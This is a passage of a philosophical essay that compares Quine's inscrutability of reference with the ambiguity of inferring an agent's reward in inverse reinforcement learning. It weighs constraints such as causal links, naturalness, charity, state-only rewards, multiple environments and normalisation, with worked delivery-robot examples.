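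An interpretation can also assign a word different referents at different times. Suppose "London" always refers to Everest on one interpretation and always to the Moon on another, with the other words in each adjusted to match. Williams shows how to splice two such interpretations into one that follows the first until noon and the second from then on. At any moment it coincides with one of the two, so every sentence always has the right truth value. Anyone who thinks an interpretation only has to get the truth values of sentences right can't rule it out, and so has to say that no fact settles whether "London" changed its referent at noon.

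This goes further than the original thesis, because it could be settled that "London" refers to the same thing all day without being settled what that thing is.

Williams thinks the further conclusion is too much to accept, because reasoning takes time. Someone who thinks "Annie is female" and then "Jen is female" may conclude that Annie and Jen are female. The form of this argument guarantees a true conclusion from true premises only when we evaluate them all in the same context. "It is now five o'clock, so it is now five o'clock" has a good form, but the conclusion is false if the speaker takes an hour to reach it. Williams concludes that a good inference requires the words to keep their referents throughout. If no fact ever settles that they do, no inference is definitely good.

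Timothy Williamson suggested that time doesn't matter here, because reasoning relates beliefs that a person can hold at once. Williams replies that the context can differ even between sentences considered together, and invents the word "blig" to show this. "Blig" refers to the main connective of the sentence it appears in, such as "and", or to the Taj Mahal if the sentence has no connective. "Blig is the Taj Mahal" is therefore true, but "Blig is the Taj Mahal and blig is the Taj Mahal" is false.

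A defender of Quine could instead question whether good inference requires stable referents. On the spliced interpretation, the same one-to-one function changes the referents of every name and predicate at noon, so the change alone can't make a true sentence false. If the premises of a valid argument are true before noon, the conclusion is also true then, and it remains true afterwards. "It is now five o'clock" is different because "now" changes its referent while the other words keep theirs. On this reply, words may change their referents during an argument as long as they all change together. Williams's objection then fails unless there is an independent reason to demand stable referents.

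Switching versions partway through causes more trouble for rewards, because a return adds up rewards from different times. If the delivery robot's rewards switch from the original to the shaped version while it is in the workshop, it gets 0 for entering and −4 for leaving, a total that neither version would give. The switch does no harm if the robot plans each move afresh and uses only one version within each plan, since both versions make the same move optimal.

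### Differences that never show

These cases suggest a dilemma for anyone who finds Quine's kind of indeterminacy in either subject, since there seems to be no way for a difference to be real if no fact settles it. Suppose two assignments have agreed on everything observable so far. If some change of circumstances would make them disagree, the choice between them is merely underdetermined, and we could settle it by making the change. If no change would ever make them disagree, the difference is redundant, like the difference between two units of measurement.

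Redistribution fits the first half of the dilemma. Drying the floor shows whether the robot has reward A or reward B, provided that drying it doesn't change the robot's reward. We can check this for a robot whose reward is stored in a file, but it is harder to check for a commuter whose train line closes. She may have had no settled attitude to buses until she had to take one, so her first choice of bus may create a preference rather than reveal one she already had.

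Shaping is harder to classify. It can affect behaviour when the discount factor changes, but if the discount factor represents the agent's patience, changing it arguably creates a different agent. Shaping can also affect behaviour while the agent is learning, but different starting estimates could always explain the same behaviour. A defender of the units view can therefore treat potentials as redundant for an agent that has a fixed discount factor and has finished learning, though they still matter to an engineer who wants to reuse the reward in a more impatient robot.

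A robot that picks the highest return under R and one that picks the lowest return under −R are a counterexample to the second half of the dilemma. They would act alike in any circumstances, but the difference between them matters to someone building a helper robot to serve the reward of one of them. To save the dilemma, one would have to say either that facts about that robot's internal workings settle which reward it has, or that there is no correct reward for the helper to serve.

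Quine would probably answer that the dilemma confuses evidence with facts. As his view of the two geometries shows, he wouldn't accept that a difference is redundant merely because no observation could reveal it. His reason for denying that there is a fact about reference is that the physical facts fit both interpretations. He can also insist that the interpretations differ, since one assigns London to the name "London" and the other assigns Everest to it.

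Davidson would reply that 50 and 127 are different numbers too, yet a table can be both 50 inches and 127 centimetres long. If "refers to" is incomplete until we choose a scheme, as "has a length of" is until we choose a unit, then the two interpretations don't conflict and the difference between them is redundant. If "refers to" expresses a single relation between words and things, they do conflict, and Quine has to explain how they can be equally correct.

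## Whether further constraints can single out one reference or one reward

An engineer can learn the delivery robot's rewards by reading its file. She can also agree with her colleagues to write the rewards so that going direct always gets 0. Both methods narrow a class of reward functions to one, but she learns about the robot only from the file. Philosophers and reward researchers have proposed many constraints that narrow a class in this way. For each, we can ask whether it is evidence about the speaker or agent, or only a convention of the interpreter.

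### What causes people to use a name

Reynolds credits Michael Devitt and Robert Kirk with a familiar objection to Quine's argument. According to the causal theory of reference, "London" refers to London because a chain of causes connects our use of the name to that city. Someone gave the city the name, and others learned it from them and passed it on to us. Everest played no part in this history, so an interpretation on which "London" refers to Everest is wrong, even though it gives every sentence the right truth value.

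Quine has to reply that such links don't bear on meaning, and his later work makes this reply a little harder to defend. In *Word and Object*, the evidence for a translation extended only as far as the speaker's sense organs. As Reynolds points out, *Pursuit of Truth* appeals instead to the situations that speakers perceive, which can include whatever stimulated the sense organs. Quine can still answer that fog in London prompts people to accept a whole sentence, and that this doesn't determine what each of its words contributes.

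The causal theory also leaves some choices of reference open. If a dog causes our uses of "Fido", it is hard to deny that the region of space and time the dog fills causes them too. Williams calls inscrutability "extreme" when "London" could equally well refer to Sydney, and "moderate" when the candidate referents are as close as rabbits and their parts. Causal links count mainly against the extreme kind.

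### Putnam's reply that a constraint is more theory

Putnam had a general reply to proposals like this. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) leads up to it with a detective who uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The description can pick someone out because the detective's other words already have referents. Suppose we tried to give all our words their referents at once, by letting them refer to whatever makes our whole theory of the world true. Almost any world with enough things in it contains objects and sets that would make the theory true, and usually many different selections of them would. Our theory could then hardly be false, however badly we had gone wrong.

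We might try to stop "London" from referring to Everest by adding that a name refers to the thing that causes people to use it. Putnam treats this as one more sentence that an interpretation must make true. A proxy function can reinterpret "causes" just as it reinterpreted "refers to", so that the added sentence is true and "London" still refers to Everest.

Lewis answers that the constraint is that a name's referent should actually cause its use, not that a sentence about causes should come out true. Similarly, if a fairground ride admits only people over 1.2 metres tall, a shorter child doesn't qualify by redefining "metre".

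Lewis thinks Putnam's reply seems stronger than it is for two reasons. The first, which he takes from Devitt, is that the rules of debate favour the sceptic, who can demand proof that the words used to describe any constraint have definite referents. The philosopher can't win this exchange, but the description may still be correct. The second is that people are tempted to think words refer as they do only because we decided they should. If so, every constraint would be something we say or think, and therefore more theory. Lewis concludes that this idea is false, and that our decisions don't even settle what kind of fact fixes reference.

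He also finds Putnam inconsistent. Putnam allowed that people could refer to definite things if their minds grasped them by some supernatural means, but if we can reinterpret "causes", we can also reinterpret "grasps".

Lewis's answer seems right as a reply to Putnam, but it doesn't show that any particular constraint holds. Lewis believes some constraint must hold because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible. That won't persuade Quine, who accepts that reference is inscrutable and doesn't need Putnam's reply. Quine can give "causes" its ordinary meaning, agree that London and not Everest causes our uses of "London", and still deny that reference consists in this causal relation. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't refute the causal theory, but its defenders still have to persuade Quine that reference depends on causes.

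### Natural referents

Lewis thought the causal theory worked less often than its supporters believed. He preferred a constraint proposed by G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not a realist himself. Most of the sets we could form are miscellaneous, but a few are more natural because they group things that are really alike. Under Merrill's constraint, other things being equal, the correct interpretation assigns words to the more natural sets.

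For Lewis, naturalness comes in degrees. The silver things form a more natural set than the metal things, which form a more natural set than the green things. The "grue" things are less natural still. "Grue" is an invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. We can still refer to something unnatural if we have good reason to, as we do with the word "grue". The correct interpretations best balance choosing natural referents with making our theory true.

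Everest is as natural an object as London, so reinterpreting the name doesn't make the interpretation less natural, but reinterpreting the predicates does. "Is foggy" now applies to whatever is f of a foggy thing, which takes longer to define than being foggy, and other predicates become more complicated in the same way. But someone who had grown up with the reinterpreted predicates would find ours more complicated. Lewis therefore starts from the properties that physics treats as fundamental, such as mass and charge, and counts a property as more natural the shorter its definition in terms of them.

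The word "cat" is a problem for Lewis's proposal, because nobody can define it in terms of mass and charge. If the definition is enormously long, some bizarre interpretation of the word might have a shorter one. Williams argues that the proposal fails unless we accept a radical view on which fundamental properties also emerge at larger scales. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that Williams's challenge doesn't affect Lewis's theory when the theory is read correctly, and that "meaning is use plus naturalness" was only a rule of thumb.

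*Lewis on magnetism* adds that Putnam's paradox is about whether our total theory could be false, not about what single words refer to. Proxy functions don't raise that problem, because they start from the ordinary interpretation and keep its false sentences false. A constraint that merely allowed our theory to be false would therefore not answer Quine's argument. To answer it, naturalness must also single out one of the interpretations that agree on the truth value of every sentence. Lewis's version could do this for London and Everest, but he thought rabbit parts were only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all, and was content with some indeterminacy.

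### Charity

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter treats speakers as mostly right and mostly consistent, judging by her own beliefs. This counts against interpreting someone who says "It is raining or it is not raining" as meaning something contradictory. It doesn't favor any one of the interpretations related by a proxy function, because a speaker has exactly as many true beliefs on one as on another. According to Williams, Davidson accepted even extreme inscrutability and thought it an insight rather than a problem.

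Charity works much like the assumption that a robot picks the highest return it can. That assumption rules out the robot that picks the lowest return under −R, but it leaves open whether entering the workshop earns 0 or 9. Charity is also hard to classify as either evidence or convention. Davidson thought an interpreter could neither discover that a speaker was an exception to it nor replace it with another principle, because without it she would have no reason to treat someone's noises as speech.

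### Rewards that depend only on the state

Lewis's distinction between stating a constraint and meeting it also applies to rewards. A researcher may assume in her model that rewards depend only on where the agent is. This assumption narrows the rewards she considers, but it is informative about the agent only if the agent's own reward meets it.

When the assumption is true, it can be very informative. As we saw, two rewards lead to the same choices in the entropy model exactly when they differ by

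B(s) − γ × (average B(s') over the next states)

for some function B on states. If neither reward depends on the action, this difference can't depend on it either. The average of B over the next states must then be the same for every action available in s.

Suppose the reward in the three-cell corridor depends only on the cell the robot is in. From the left cell, the robot can push against the wall and stay or move to the middle, so B must be equal in those two cells. From the middle it can reach either end, so B must be equal at the two ends. B is therefore the same in all three cells, and the two rewards differ only by the constant (1 − γ)B.

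This depends on the dynamics. If the robot can't push against the walls, it has to return to the middle from either end. When γ is 0.9, we can then add 10 to the reward for the middle cell and subtract 9 from the reward for each end without changing its behaviour. The robot is in the middle on every other step whatever it does, so the changes affect all its options equally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives state-only rewards and deterministic transitions as examples of the strong conditions under which a popular method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can recover a reward.

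Observation can also show that the assumption is false. In the corridor with walls the robot can push, the logarithm of its odds of moving right is γ times the difference in value between the two cells it could reach. The difference in value between the two end cells is the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells, so the odds in the middle must be the product of the odds at the ends. If the odds are 2 to 1 in the left cell and 3 to 1 in the right cell, they must be 6 to 1 in the middle. The reward is then 1.01 higher for the right cell than for the left, and 0.08 lower for the middle than for the left. If the odds at the ends are the same but the robot moves left and right equally often from the middle, no reward of this kind fits. The reward may also depend on the direction of movement, perhaps because one direction uses more battery.

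Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because shaping turns a reward that depends only on the cell into others that depend on the action and fit just as well.

### The same agent in two environments

Skalse credits Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with showing in 2021 that observers can reduce the ambiguity by combining what they learn in several environments. We can see how from the equation for a reward in the entropy model:

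r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average V(s') over the next states).

The observer knows the policy π, the dynamics and γ. Any choice of the values V gives a reward that explains the policy, which is why one environment isn't enough. If the agent has the same reward in a second environment, the observer can write the equation again with the second policy, dynamics and discount factor. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

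log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ × (average V₁(s') in the first environment) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ × (average V₂(s') in the second environment)

for every state and action. With three states and two actions, this is six equations for six unknown values. They can't determine all six, because adding the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends doesn't change behaviour in either environment. They determine everything else if the two environments differ enough. To be exact, the only functions B₁ and B₂ that satisfy

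B₁(s) − γ₁ × (average B₁(s')) = B₂(s) − γ₂ × (average B₂(s'))

for every state and action must be constants, where each average uses its own environment's dynamics.

The delivery robot shows how this works with two discount factors. Suppose the robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and can only go direct or take the detour. It takes the detour 80% of the time when γ is 0.9 and 27% of the time when γ is 0.5. From these frequencies, the detour is worth 1.4 more than going direct in the first case and 1 less in the second. Let x be the reward for leaving the workshop, and let d be the reward for entering it minus the reward for going direct. Then

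d + 0.9x = 1.4

d + 0.5x = −1

so x is 6 and d is −4. This rules out the shaped rewards, which give −4 for leaving. The observer still can't tell whether the two rewards at the depot are 4 and 0 or 14 and 10, because the robot collects one of them on every trip.

A change in the dynamics can also determine x. If the detour reached the workshop only half the time and otherwise led straight to the dock, and the reward for taking it stayed the same, the second equation would be d + 0.45x = −1.3, and x would again be 6.

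Not every change helps. In the corridor where the robot can't push against the walls, swapping its motor wires would make it go left when it tries to go right. The robot would still be in the middle on every other step, so adding 10 there and subtracting 9 at the ends would still make no difference.

If the two environments differ only slightly, estimating x accurately also requires a lot of data. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.05 in one of the measured gaps changes the estimate of x by 0.125. With 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes it by 5. The method works only if the reward is the same in both environments.

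### Goals that change rarely or have few parts

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study an even more ambiguous problem, where the reward can change from step to step. Their example is an agent that explores, gets thirsty and heads for water, and later goes home. The observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and the task lasts a fixed number of steps. Since the values in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's equation can change at every step, a huge range of changing rewards fits any policy.

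One way to choose among the candidate rewards is to look for the one that changes least often. An algorithm can do this by starting at the last step and working backwards, using a single fixed reward for as many steps as one can explain. When no fixed reward can also explain the next step, the algorithm records a switch and starts again from there. Shehab and colleagues prove that this method finds the smallest possible number of switches in reasonable computing time.

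The algorithm was tested in a grid of 25 cells, with agents whose rewards changed at five random moments in 50 steps. Given the agent's exact policy, it found all five switches for each of ten sets of random rewards. It did equally well with policies estimated from 8 million recorded journeys, but found only 3.5 switches on average from 1 million journeys and 1.1 from 200,000. With little data, many policies are consistent with the recorded journeys, and the algorithm looks for one that it can explain with few switches.

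The other method assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted combination of a few features, such as being at home or near water, though the observer doesn't know which. Shehab and colleagues put each step's rewards in a column of a table and look for the table with the lowest rank, meaning the fewest columns from which we can build all the others. Finding the lowest rank is too hard to compute in general, so they minimise a standard substitute called the nuclear norm.

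In a test with two features, they used the learned rewards to predict what the agent would do after the grid was changed to include either barriers or sticky cells, where the agent tended to get stuck. They scored the predictions by log-likelihood, where higher is better. With barriers, the true reward scored −1.250, the learned one −1.252, and two earlier methods −1.324 and −1.355. With sticky cells, the scores in the same order were −1.222, −1.244, −1.328 and −1.278.

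These results are impressive, but Shehab and colleagues built the agents to fit the assumptions. The theorem guarantees only the fewest switches, and the agent's goals may have changed more often. For a real animal or person, "goals change rarely" is a hypothesis that could be false. Shehab and colleagues also defend it by appeal to Occam's razor, which makes it sound more like a rule for choosing between explanations. Simplicity is easier to use here than it was for separating planners from rewards, because the entropy model already fixes the planner.

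### Normalising a reward

Economists, as we saw, pick one reward from each class by fixing the reward for a reference action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this kind of normalisation. The researcher chooses weights μ(a | s) for the actions and requires the weighted average reward in each state to equal a chosen number g(s):

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

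Putting all the weight on one action gives the economists' version, while equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state add up to zero.

We could normalise the delivery robot's rewards by setting those for going direct and for leaving the workshop to 0. The reward for entering must then be 1.4. This gives a unique set of rewards, but they are no more likely to be the robot's own. They predict its choices perfectly when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, they make the detour optimal, though a robot with the original rewards should go direct.

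The same formula can express evidence if g comes from a measurement. Suppose the robot's owner records its average earnings at each place, but not what it did there. The averages are 0.8 at the depot and 6 at the workshop. The robot's choices show that the detour is worth 1.4 more than going direct, so entering the workshop must earn 4 less than going direct. Since the robot takes the detour four times in five, an average of 0.8 at the depot means that entering the workshop earns 0 and going direct earns 4. Domain knowledge can also provide evidence. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests that an outside option may reasonably be given an immediate reward of zero, which is a claim about the agent if the option really brings nothing.

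Fixing the overall size of a reward doesn't add information either. A robot that slightly prefers the detour might take it 50.25% of the time, and one that slightly prefers going direct might take it 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the records could make us confuse the two, although they rank the routes in opposite ways. Skalse proves that we can't exclude such nearly indifferent robots by considering only rewards of a certain size, because shaping can make the numbers as large as we like without making the robot any less indifferent.

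### What a learner's preference can't guarantee

Learning programs always have some way of choosing between rewards that fit the data equally well, such as a preference for small numbers or simple formulas. One might hope that a well-chosen preference would make the ambiguity harmless.

Skalse proves that a learner can't guarantee the right result by preferring some of the rewards that fit the data over others. Suppose R₁ and R₂ would produce the same data but give different results in some use. The learner sees the same data whichever of them the agent has, so it returns the same reward both times. That reward gives only one result in the intended use, which must be wrong for either R₁ or R₂. So the learner can guarantee the right result for every possible agent only if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result, in which case it doesn't matter which one the learner prefers.

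For example, suppose a learner watches the robot at a discount factor of 0.9 and, from the rewards that fit its behaviour, chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares. This reward is roughly −0.5 for going direct, 0.5 for entering the workshop and 0.45 for leaving. Under it, the detour is optimal at a discount factor of 0.5, which is correct only if the robot has the shaped rewards rather than the original ones.

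If the use tolerates small errors, choosing a reward from the middle of the class can help a little. Such a reward may be only half as far from each of the two extremes as they are from each other, and no reward can be closer than that to both.

The proof allows the agent to have any reward, so we could try to narrow the possibilities by finding out more about the agent. Skalse considers restricting the agent's possible rewards while letting the learner return any reward that fits the data. This helps little when the dynamics or the discount factor change, because every reward produces the same data as some very different reward, which the learner might return.

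Restricting both can work. Suppose we know that the robot earns 4 for going direct and nothing for entering the workshop, and we let the learner consider only rewards with those values. Then 6 is the only value for leaving that fits the robot's behaviour, and the learner will give the right advice at any discount factor. But if the robot has the shaped rewards, a learner with the same restriction still returns 6 and gives the wrong advice at a discount factor of 0.5.

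This kind of knowledge can also protect against other mistakes. Skalse describes a task that always ends on the second step and gives a reward only on that step. An observer who uses the wrong discount factor for this task will still rank the policies correctly, because the error multiplies every return by the same amount. In most tasks, the same mistake could reverse the ranking.

### Evidence, convention and the three views

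| Constraint | Is it evidence? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal links | Yes, if causes help to fix reference | Dogs or the regions they fill |
| Natural referents | Yes, if words do refer to natural candidates | Rabbits or their parts |
| Charity | Neither evidence nor an optional convention | All proxy functions |
| State-only rewards | Yes, if true of the agent | A constant, under suitable dynamics |
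| A second environment | Yes, if the reward stays the same | A constant, if the environments differ enough |
| Few switches or features | Yes, if true of the agent | Other rewards that are equally simple |
| Normalisation | Only if a measurement supports it | Nothing in the model, but the choice may be arbitrary |

The two results show the same kind of indeterminacy only if no further evidence could narrow the set of interpretations or rewards that each leaves open. Shaping doesn't meet this condition, since behavior in a second environment can reveal the potentials. The opposite planners are a better example, because they act alike in every environment and we can exclude one of them only by assuming that the agent is roughly rational. For reference, the condition depends on Quine's claim that neither causes nor naturalness affects meaning. If either does, interpretations that agree on every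 sentence may still not be equally correct.

If equivalent rewards are like different units of measurement, normalisations should be conventions, and most are. But the choice of a unit shouldn't affect predictions of what an agent will do when its circumstances change, and the choice of potential in the workshop example does. A defender can still apply the comparison to the differences between rewards that remain after we have watched the agent in enough environments, such as a constant added to every reward in a task that never ends. For reference, the comparison fits Davidson's view, because his principle of charity gives no reason to prefer one proxy function to another, but not a causal theory, on which assigning Everest to "London" is a mistake.

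The constraints determine different things, which gives some support to the view that shaping is the wrong counterpart. A second environment helps an observer find the size of a reward when she already knows which states are which, whereas a causal constraint determines what a symbol stands for. If causes fix what the numbers in the corridor robot's memory represent, 3 stands for the right cell, and the reading on which it stands for the left cell is wrong even though it fits everything the robot does.
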